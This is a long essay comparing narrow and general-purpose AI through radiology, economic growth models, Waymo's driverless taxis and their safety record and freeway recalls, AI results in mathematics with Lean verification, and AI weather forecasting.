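Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and a recruiting site listed 7,469 vacancies in May 2026. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

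Hinton has since said that the prediction was only about analysing images, and on that point it was at least partly right. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* counts more than 500 FDA-cleared AI imaging products, some of which beat radiologists on standard tests. The products have done less well in ordinary hospitals. Most look for a single finding in a single kind of image, and Mousa reports that accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital the developers did not use. One radiologist described a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

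Payment rules and malpractice insurance also keep a doctor involved. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that software makes alone, since one faulty program could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed. Even with better software, both obstacles would remain until the government and insurers changed their rules.

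Reading scans faster can also increase demand for them. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive with ordinary X-rays and 98% more productive with CT scans, and no radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors ordered more scans because the results came back sooner. Across the United States, imaging per insured patient rose 60% between 2000 and 2008. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, where making something cheaper to use can increase its use so much that total spending rises. The effect should be weaker in a screening programme like Sweden's, where the number of mammograms depends on how many women the programme invites.

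None of this proves that AI created jobs for radiologists. Americans have grown older and more of them have health insurance, which would have raised demand anyway, and by one estimate Mousa cites, only 48% of radiologists used AI at all in 2024. But AI's good performance on one task was not enough to remove the job. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, draws a similar lesson for other professions but excludes AGI from it. A system that could do all of a radiologist's tasks would leave the radiologist no other tasks to move to.

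### From one hospital to the whole economy

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied much the same reasoning to the entire US economy in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024. The paper relies on a version of Hulten's theorem. If AI lowers the cost of some tasks, productivity rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average saving on them. Productivity here means *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment.

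Acemoglu took the share of tasks from two earlier studies. By the first, AI could affect tasks worth 19.9% of the economy. By the second, companies would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of such tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two leaves 4.6% of the economy. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments in which AI made customer-service agents 14% more productive and cut the time for writing tasks by 40%, which gives 27%. That is a saving on labour, and labour accounts for only about 53.5% of the cost of these tasks, so the total cost falls by 14.4%. The whole calculation is:

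0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore rise by about 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year.

The models available in 2026 have made three of those four numbers out of date. The 19.9% comes from 2023 ratings of what the language models of that time could speed up, before models could work for hours as agents. The 23% comes from a computer vision study of whether a company would recover the cost of building its own camera inspection system. A company can now rent a general-purpose model that someone else has trained, and the cost of running a given workload keeps falling. The 27% comes from people using early chat assistants. A worker who delegates a whole task to an agent might save much more, although checking the result takes time.

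If companies automated every task in the 19.9% and saved 54% of the labour instead of 27%, productivity would rise by about 5.7% in a decade, almost nine times Acemoglu's figure but still far short of an industrial revolution. The economists Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with different evidence and estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, a similar rate. The share of the economy that AI can affect limits the total gain, just as the share of the day a radiologist spends reading scans limits how much AI can help.

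The formula has a more serious gap, because it treats AI as a way to make existing tasks cheaper. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that this leaves out the most important ways AI could raise productivity, especially through research. An AI that helps scientists find new technologies could raise productivity even in industries that never use AI. The critique suggests that even a modest shift of research towards computing could double the rate of productivity growth. Estimating that effect requires a model of economic growth.

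### Weak links and explosive growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, built such a model around the idea of *weak links* in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). Every task in the model is essential, and no amount of one can make up for a lack of another. The usual illustration is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, although almost everything else on board worked.

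A number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily plenty of one task makes up for scarcity in another. Jones and Tonetti assume that it is below 1. The mathematics is simplest when σ is ½, where total output *Y* depends on the output of the separate tasks like this:

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + 1/*Y*₃ + …

Suppose there are three tasks and each produces 3 units. The right-hand side adds up to 1, so total output is 1. If machines then produce unlimited amounts of the first two, those terms fall to zero and total output rises to 3, the output of the one remaining task. Automating two-thirds of the work has tripled output, which matches 1/(1 − *s*) when *s* is 2/3. The limit on a radiologist's day is therefore a special case of the limit on the economy. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so by the same formula an infinite supply of it would make the country only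 about 2% richer.

The past offers some support for this. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti estimated that if Americans had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines for tasks already automated, about 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened.

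Improving a narrow AI system at a fixed set of tasks adds less and less, and by that estimate most growth has come from giving machines more tasks. A program that read mammograms perfectly would add little to what the Swedish clinics already have, but one that also took over other parts of the service could add a lot. The 87% is a rough figure, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks people had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

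Their model also includes the production of ideas. Automation helps people invent better machines, which then automate more tasks, so growth speeds up. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth eventually explodes, and incomes become infinite around 2060. Incomes cannot actually be infinite, so the model stops being usable at that point. The dates are also sensitive to the details. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026), written less than three weeks before the paper's current draft, quotes figures from an earlier draft that put a detectable explosion some time after 2100.

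Other economists and AI researchers expect the explosion much sooner. The best-developed example is GATE, a model that the research group Epoch AI published in 2025. In GATE, companies invest in chips and better algorithms, the growing supply of computation lets AI take over a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more chips. Once AI can do every task, a country can double its workforce by doubling its chips instead of waiting for children to grow up. Output then grows as fast as people can reinvest it, and if AI does the research too, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

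GATE also accounts for bottlenecks, since it treats tasks as complements. It differs from the slower forecasts in how soon it assumes machines will take over the last tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, growth explodes once they do. In the table above, automating 90% of a job allows ten times the output and automating 99% allows a hundred times, so most of the gain comes at the end. Accordingly, Jones (2026) says in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

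Nobody can settle that timing from past data, because no economy has come close to automating everything. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The forecast is higher mainly because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. The speed at which general-purpose models improved in 2025 and 2026 supports that expectation for work done on a computer. It is weaker evidence about nursing or building, and no evidence about tasks that the law reserves for people. The physician's final reading of a scan is one of those tasks, so a better model would not remove that weak link.

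The results of these models depend on how many tasks are automated, whether by one system or by thousands that do one each. They imply that narrow systems could produce change on the scale of the industrial revolution only if together they covered nearly all the work in the economy, including research. Change within one sector would require much less automation. Jones adds that weak links may also make the dangers of AI arrive sooner. Increasing output requires strengthening nearly every link, but an attacker needs to break only one, for example by using an AI that excels at software to attack the financial system.

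### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that forecasts of this kind give capability too much weight. Inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and changing how people and organisations work are separate stages. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little at first from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged their buildings, production lines and staff around many small motors.

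Radiology fits this argument well. The software in the Swedish trial was already in use in April 2021, but the results on interval cancers came out in January 2026. Much of that delay was unavoidable, since the researchers had to wait two years to see which women developed cancer. In the United States, a company that retrains an approved imaging model needs new approval before selling the updated version, so hospitals tend to use versions well behind the best available.

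One reply is that AI is already spreading faster than electricity did. Chicago Booth Review cites research finding that people adopted generative AI faster than the personal computer, the internet, or any other technology with comparable modern data. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that trying a tool is different from relying on it. They cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. Their answer is dated because the survey predates the agents that now do long stretches of work on their own.

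A stronger reply is that AI can do some of the work of adopting AI. An agent can connect itself to a company's software and rewrite the parts that do not fit, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. AI companies can also use their models to speed up their own research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt AI. The reply undermines the comparison with electricity where a shortage of skilled labour delays adoption, but it has much less force where the delay comes from a trial, a licence or an insurance policy, as it often does in medicine.

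The productivity statistics show no explosion so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That is about the average since 1947 and better than the rate of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Adding Aghion and Bunel's 0.7 points to the 2007–2019 rate would give roughly the current figure, but many explanations that do not involve AI could also account for it. Acemoglu's tenth of a point would be too small to notice. The official figures would also record little of what the Swedish trial achieved, because finding a cancer two years earlier hardly changes output per hour.

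## Driverless taxis on open roads

Radiologists still have plenty of other work when software reads mammograms, but driving is nearly all of a taxi driver's job, and Waymo's cars now do it with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

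### From the sensors to the steering

A Waymo car observes the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflections of laser light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three neural networks that use these signals to drive the car. The first combines the signals over time and identifies the objects around the car. The second examines the camera images for anything unusual that should affect the car's route. The third uses both outputs to predict how other road users will move and generate a path for the car. A separate program checks that path before the car follows it.

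Waymo uses the second network because an empty lane is not always safe. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning on the road ahead, and the network can prompt the car to turn around even if the lanes beside the fire are clear. Waymo trained this network using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, so that it could draw on Gemini's broad knowledge of the world. It also refined the network on driving data. The full networks are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them and installs those.

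The cars also depend on Waymo mapping their roads in advance and on remote workers, whom a car can ask for more information about a confusing scene. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the cars are therefore "highly automated" but not autonomous. Waymo disagrees and cites an outside audit that found the cars autonomous by industry standards.

The finished system is still narrow because it only drives, but it was built partly with Gemini, a general-purpose model. Waymo was carrying passengers without drivers three years before Google released Gemini, so driverless taxis did not require a general-purpose model. Measuring how much Gemini contributes to today's service would require comparing the same cars with and without the Gemini-trained network.

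### How the safety comparison works

By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five areas without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The count includes crashes that other people caused.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury, all five areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
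| Any injury, Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| Any injury, San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Any injury, Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's researchers calculated the figures for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the same counties, counting only passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. They also raised the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo has to report all of its own. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%.

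The cars' advantage over human drivers is largest at intersections, where they had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 404. It is smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared to about 169 for human drivers. In many of these, another driver presumably hit the taxi, which better software can do little to prevent.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues set out the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, but they work for Waymo. The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Researchers took the crash reports that self-driving companies filed from 2021 to 2024, discarded about a quarter, such as duplicates and incidents off public roads, and judged which of the rest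 an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

The results for single cities are less certain. In San Francisco, Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. In Austin, IIHS found 4% more police-reportable crashes, but the sample was small. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they count different crashes over different years. But much of Waymo's 90% figure depends on the accuracy of the injury crash rate it uses for human drivers in San Francisco, which is more than three times the rate it uses for Phoenix.

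The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes one sceptic, Henry Liu, who had not seen any unbiased and transparent analysis of the cars' safety. The IIHS study largely addresses that complaint for Waymo, but not for its competitors. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) explains that they do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from old miles may be a poor guide to the safety of the current cars. Waymo concedes that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and that none of its five areas gets much snow. It also excludes freeways, where its cars had problems in 2026, from the comparison.

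### The closed lanes

Freeways have no cyclists, pedestrians or complicated intersections, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes that driving on them without a human supervisor is very difficult. He writes that Google's cars could handle freeways under supervision by 2013. Waymo did not offer passengers freeway trips in California until November 2025.

In April 2026, Waymo recorded six cases in Phoenix of its cars driving past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo took its cars off freeways and recalled 3,871 of them. It told the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that the software had failed to recognise the construction zones, had put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or both (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report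 26E035*, 2026). In response, Waymo improved the software's recognition of construction, added measures to keep cars away from planned closures, and increased remote assistance. All the driverless cars had the new software by 29 June, and freeway rides resumed over the summer.

The same thing then happened again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic.

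California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban stays in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas, and rides on city streets continued (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in closed lanes, but by the end of November it still had no fix.

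### Whether rare situations need general intelligence

Critics of driverless cars have long predicted that they would struggle with unusual situations. A trained system does well when the road resembles its training data, but new situations keep arising that do not. People handle these by reasoning about what is going on, so critics conclude that a car that is safe everywhere would need something like general intelligence. A 2023 essay in Communications of the ACM presented much of this argument, objecting that the safety of driverless cars depended too heavily on data and too little on reasoning.

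Waymo responds that few situations stay rare for a large fleet. Waymo (2026) writes that its cars meet one-in-a-million events every week. The company rehearses such events in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. It can also create new ones with a generative model, which Waymo (2026) shows turning a recorded drive into an encounter with a wrong-way vehicle. On this view, more data, maps and human help can make up for a lack of general intelligence.

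The closed lanes are poor evidence for the critics in one respect, because construction is "hardly a rare condition of highway driving", as the columnist Bob Sullivan (2026) writes in *As AI enteres the real world, it’s going to crash*. But they also count against Waymo's answer, because Waymo had known about the problem since April and its cars still drove into construction zones after it responded with better software, better handling of planned closures and more human help.

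Waymo's attempt to make its cars wait for stopped school buses may have failed too. The company reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars had stopped for a bus and then moved off while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining happened after the update meant to prevent this, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

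Some of the failures do seem to come from a lack of understanding. Claims Journal also describes a collision in which a car obeyed an officer directing traffic until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A person would have assumed that the officer was still there. A driver who sees cones also knows that there may be workers on foot behind them, and will not swerve in to avoid a lesser hazard. Waymo's Gemini-trained network is meant to supply this kind of understanding, yet Waymo had described it four months before the first incidents in Phoenix. Knowledge from a general-purpose model was evidently not enough, at least in a form small enough to run in a car. Nobody has tested whether a more general system would have stayed out of the closed lanes, or shown that people enter them less often per mile than Waymo's cars do.

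Speed may explain part of the difficulty. On a city street, a confused car can usually stop and wait for help from a remote worker. On a freeway at 65 miles an hour, it travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds the worker might need to understand the scene, and stopping in a moving lane is dangerous. Human help is therefore a weaker safeguard on freeways, however intelligent the car is. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying these cars safely at scale takes more than better AI.

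Waymo can also choose not to drive in conditions that its cars handle badly. NHTSA (2026) records that after Waymo's software let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Engineers class Waymo's cars as Level 4, which means they drive without supervision but only under certain conditions. A Level 5 car, which does not yet exist, could drive under all conditions. The argument about rare situations is much stronger against Level 5, because a Level 4 service can exclude situations it cannot handle and still provide half a million paid rides a week.

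### Jobs, trips and the size of the change

Waymo still does a tiny part of American driving. Its driverless total was just over 170 million miles at the end of 2025 (Tsui, 2026, *ML at Waymo*), 220 million at the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026), and 271.3 million by June. That is about 50 million miles a quarter, or 200 million a year. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, so Waymo drives about one mile in 16,000, or a slightly larger share if these totals omit miles driven in its newest areas. Its share of trips is similar. If 340 million Americans each make two or three trips a day, they make about six billion a week, and Waymo provides one in 12,000.

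The effect on jobs must also be small. A driver who gave two rides an hour for 40 hours a week would give 80 rides, so about 6,000 full-time drivers could do the work of Waymo's 4,488 cars. Several million Americans drive for a living, most of them in trucks and vans. If the total is three million, 6,000 drivers are about 0.2% of it. Fewer than 6,000 people will have lost work, because some passengers would otherwise have driven themselves or taken a bus.

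Replacing all three million drivers would be a disaster for many of them, but they make up only about 2% of American workers, so the weak-links arithmetic would limit the gain in output to roughly 2%. Many truck drivers also load and secure cargo, which a machine that only drives could not do. The larger benefits would hardly appear in output. They would come from freeing the hours that people now spend driving themselves and from preventing crashes, of which police record nearly six million each year.

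None of this will probably happen quickly. Even if Waymo's mileage began to double every year, it would take almost 11 years to reach a tenth of American driving. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, cites self-driving cars as an example of how slowly technology spreads when it depends on new hardware.

So far, driverless taxis have not reached even "narrowly transformative", the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels, because people could still reverse the change. Waymo owns all of its cars and needs permits to run them, and a single state agency got them off California's freeways. Driverless taxis could reach the lowest level if they took over most paid driving and cities came to rely on them. The middle level requires a change as broad as the one the internal combustion engine brought about. That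 would probably take cars that can go almost anywhere in almost any weather, the kind of driving most likely to require general intelligence.

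## How general-purpose models overtook specialised ones in mathematics

Specialised systems still lead in predicting protein shapes, sorting mammograms and driving taxis, and until 2024 they also led in mathematics. General-purpose models have since passed them there, first on contest problems for school pupils and then on questions that professional mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

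### From silver to gold at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Contestants get six problems, each worth seven points, and write full proofs in two sessions of four and a half hours each. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's problems.

AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it was trained. The company first adapted Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into formal ones. A second network then tried to prove or disprove each problem by searching through possible next steps. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, the network trained on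 it, which prepared it for harder problems. An earlier program, AlphaZero, learned chess and Go by the same method. During the contest, AlphaProof kept training on variations of a problem that it generated itself, until it solved the original.

AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a conventional program that applies the rules of geometry. The language model suggests additions to the diagram, such as an extra point, and the program works out what follows. The system solved the contest's geometry problem in 19 seconds.

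Neither system could read the exam paper, so people translated the problems by hand. Translation errors do little harm in training, because AlphaProof can still learn from proving or disproving a mistranslated problem, but in the contest any proof of a mistranslated problem would have earned no points.

A year later, an experimental OpenAI model did better under the same rules as human contestants. According to Scientific American, it was a general-purpose reasoning model, which works through a hard problem in steps and checks its work as it goes.

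| | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | OpenAI's model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 28 of 42, one point short of gold | 35 of 42, a gold-medal score |
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Form of the questions | Formal language, translated by people | Ordinary language |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Two sessions of four and a half hours |

The two exams had different problems, so the scores are not strictly comparable. OpenAI also ran its own test, although three former Olympiad medallists marked the answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold*. But the specialised systems scored lower despite having far more time, and they needed human translators. The OpenAI model had no internet access or outside tools, so it did not use Lean.

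### From contest problems to open questions

Unlike Olympiad problems, which have known solutions that a talented teenager can find in an afternoon, research problems may have no solution that anyone can find. In 2026 another of OpenAI's general-purpose models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be the same distance apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that critics had recently caught the company overstating GPT-5's part in solving other Erdős problems. This time outside mathematicians checked the proof.

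OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August, with results that an early version of Astra had found. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computation at the prices OpenAI charged for its previous model.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to OpenAI, most of the results came from one prompt to one AI agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). A month earlier, the company had needed 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computation for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations.

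*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analyses the release. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying many cases. Most of the others are general proofs. The paper estimates that the computation for an average result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. But OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made publishable progress on about one in eleven. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000, which is still less than a month's pay for many mathematicians.

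It is harder to establish that the October model is general-purpose than that it succeeded. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, objected that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how the model worked or what it had trained on. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that it might be a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI calls it only an "internal frontier model", so nobody outside the company can rule out the second possibility. The objection applies less to the earlier results. OpenAI described the models behind the Olympiad score and the Erdős disproof as general-purpose, and Astra plainly is. Those three cases are enough to support the claim that general-purpose models overtook specialised ones, even without the October release.

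### Why breadth might help with a single subject

One reason, which AlphaProof's designers identified, is that people have written very little mathematics in formal languages, while textbooks, papers and lecture notes in ordinary language supply orders of magnitude more training material. But in 2024, models trained on ordinary language tended to produce plausible steps that were wrong. Once models got better at catching their own errors, the larger supply of material became an advantage.

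Breadth may also let a model carry ideas from one subject to another. The October model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. This is a result about computation, but its proof uses two other new theorems from the same release, about elliptic curves and related parts of number theory. Few people know both fields well enough to attempt such a proof. However, a model trained only on mathematics could know both fields too. Testing whether law or poetry helps with mathematics would require training two models that differed only in whether they had seen material outside mathematics.

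The stronger reason is that a company can reuse general training. Three researchers led the work on the 2025 Olympiad model, which ended in a two-month sprint, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. They could do this because OpenAI had already paid for the underlying systems, which it could afford because programmers, lawyers and students all buy the same models. A program that only proves theorems has few customers, so its makers cannot easily justify spending as much.

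In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of trial-and-error learning in AI, observed that methods which improve with more computation tend to beat methods that rely on expert knowledge of a subject. The lesson is bitter for the researchers who spent years building that knowledge into their systems. If Sutton is right about the history of the field, money for computation matters a great deal.

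People often cite the essay in favour of general models, but it doesn't directly compare them with narrow ones. AlphaProof followed the lesson too, since it learned from millions of problems instead of from rules written by mathematicians. The lesson implies that whoever can put the most computation into a problem will probably win. In mathematics, that has been the companies that sell general-purpose models.

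### The narrow tool that general models still use

The general models still use some specialised software. A 200-page manuscript can contain a mistake that takes an expert months to find, and no university has enough experts to read 722 manuscripts quickly. Lean, a program with no training data, does the single job of checking proofs mechanically, and its result doesn't depend on how convincing an argument sounds. About 45% of the October manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three that OpenAI withdrew did.

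A Lean check only shows that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, which may not be the statement in the paper. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", which include zero in Lean. That statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

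Of the 290 results in the October release that have Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a lesser result from the paper. By contrast, the formal statement of another theorem in the release, about the zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, is easy to check. It is nine lines long and uses a definition that human experts had already checked, so a reader can confirm that it matches the intended theorem.

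Lean can also have bugs. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have been very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs. He and his colleagues responded partly by using AI. Under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, Anthropic's Claude wrote a new kernel and a proof that the kernel's method is consistent. Users can now run the same proof through several independent kernels, so a false proof would have to get past all of them.

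General-purpose models now also do the translation into Lean that people did for AlphaProof in 2024. By September 2026, one of Anthropic's internal models had translated the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of Lean. Buzzard, who had been working on a formal proof himself, titled his post about it "Anthropic has beaten me to it". *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that any mathematician who subscribes to a frontier model can now verify their own papers this way. Lean is still a narrow system, but general-purpose models now write much of what it checks and part of Lean itself.

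### The argument that specialisation wins

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that pursuing generality is a mistake. Yann LeCun, who helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI, is a co-author. The paper argues that AGI takes human intelligence as its model of generality, although our intelligence is specialised for the tasks that mattered to our survival. We feel general because we do not notice all the things we cannot do. For example, Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, yet it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him.

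Their case for specialised systems starts from limited resources. A system that spends its capacity on one task should do it better than one that spreads the same capacity over many. Training a network on several tasks can also make it worse at each of them if the tasks require conflicting changes to it. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every problem. Their main example of a successful specialised system is AlphaFold, and they conclude that we should not use the same AI to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

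Mathematics is a hard case for this argument. The theorem concerns averages over all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, so it implies little about the far smaller set that people care about. Those problems often have a lot in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help in that case. The argument about resources depends on the specialist and the generalist having the same budget, but in practice the general models have had much larger budgets.

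The paper also warns that language models become unreliable over long outputs because their errors build up. LeCun's formula for this is that if each step has a chance *e* of going wrong, the chance that *n* steps are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This holds only if the errors are independent and the model never goes back to fix one, which current models do. For a proof of 100,000 words with an error rate of one word in 10,000, the formula gives about a one in 22,000 chance that the whole proof is correct, yet the zeta function proof runs to 199 pages and has been verified in Lean.

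Goldfeder and colleagues have two good replies. The first is that many large models already route each input to a different part of the network, so they are really collections of specialists. This may well be true, but a buyer still gets a single system that does everything, so it is not a reason to build separate narrow ones. The second is that a general model given further training in mathematics alone might beat the original. The October model could be an example. In that case, making a good specialist would require building a general-purpose model first, which is no help to someone who wants to avoid building them.

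Goldfeder and colleagues also want to go beyond narrow AI. They propose aiming for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", a system that could learn to surpass people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it learns. Such a system would probably count as AGI under most current definitions, and possibly as superintelligence. They object to AGI as a description of the goal, so their argument gives little support to anyone who objects to building something that powerful.

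### Weather forecasting, where specialised models lead

Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger case with weather forecasting. A traditional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how the air in each part will change. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, has long run one of the leading models of this kind. On 25 February 2025 it began running an AI model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), alongside its physics-based one.

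AIFS learns to forecast the weather from records of past weather. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, describe three parts: one network converts the state of the atmosphere into a compact internal form, a transformer calculates how that will change, and another network converts the result into a forecast. Language models are also based on transformers, so AIFS is narrow because of its data and its task. This fits Goldfeder and colleagues' reply to Sutton that, as computation grows, engineers may need to know less about a subject to build a system for it, but the system can still gain from working on that subject alone.

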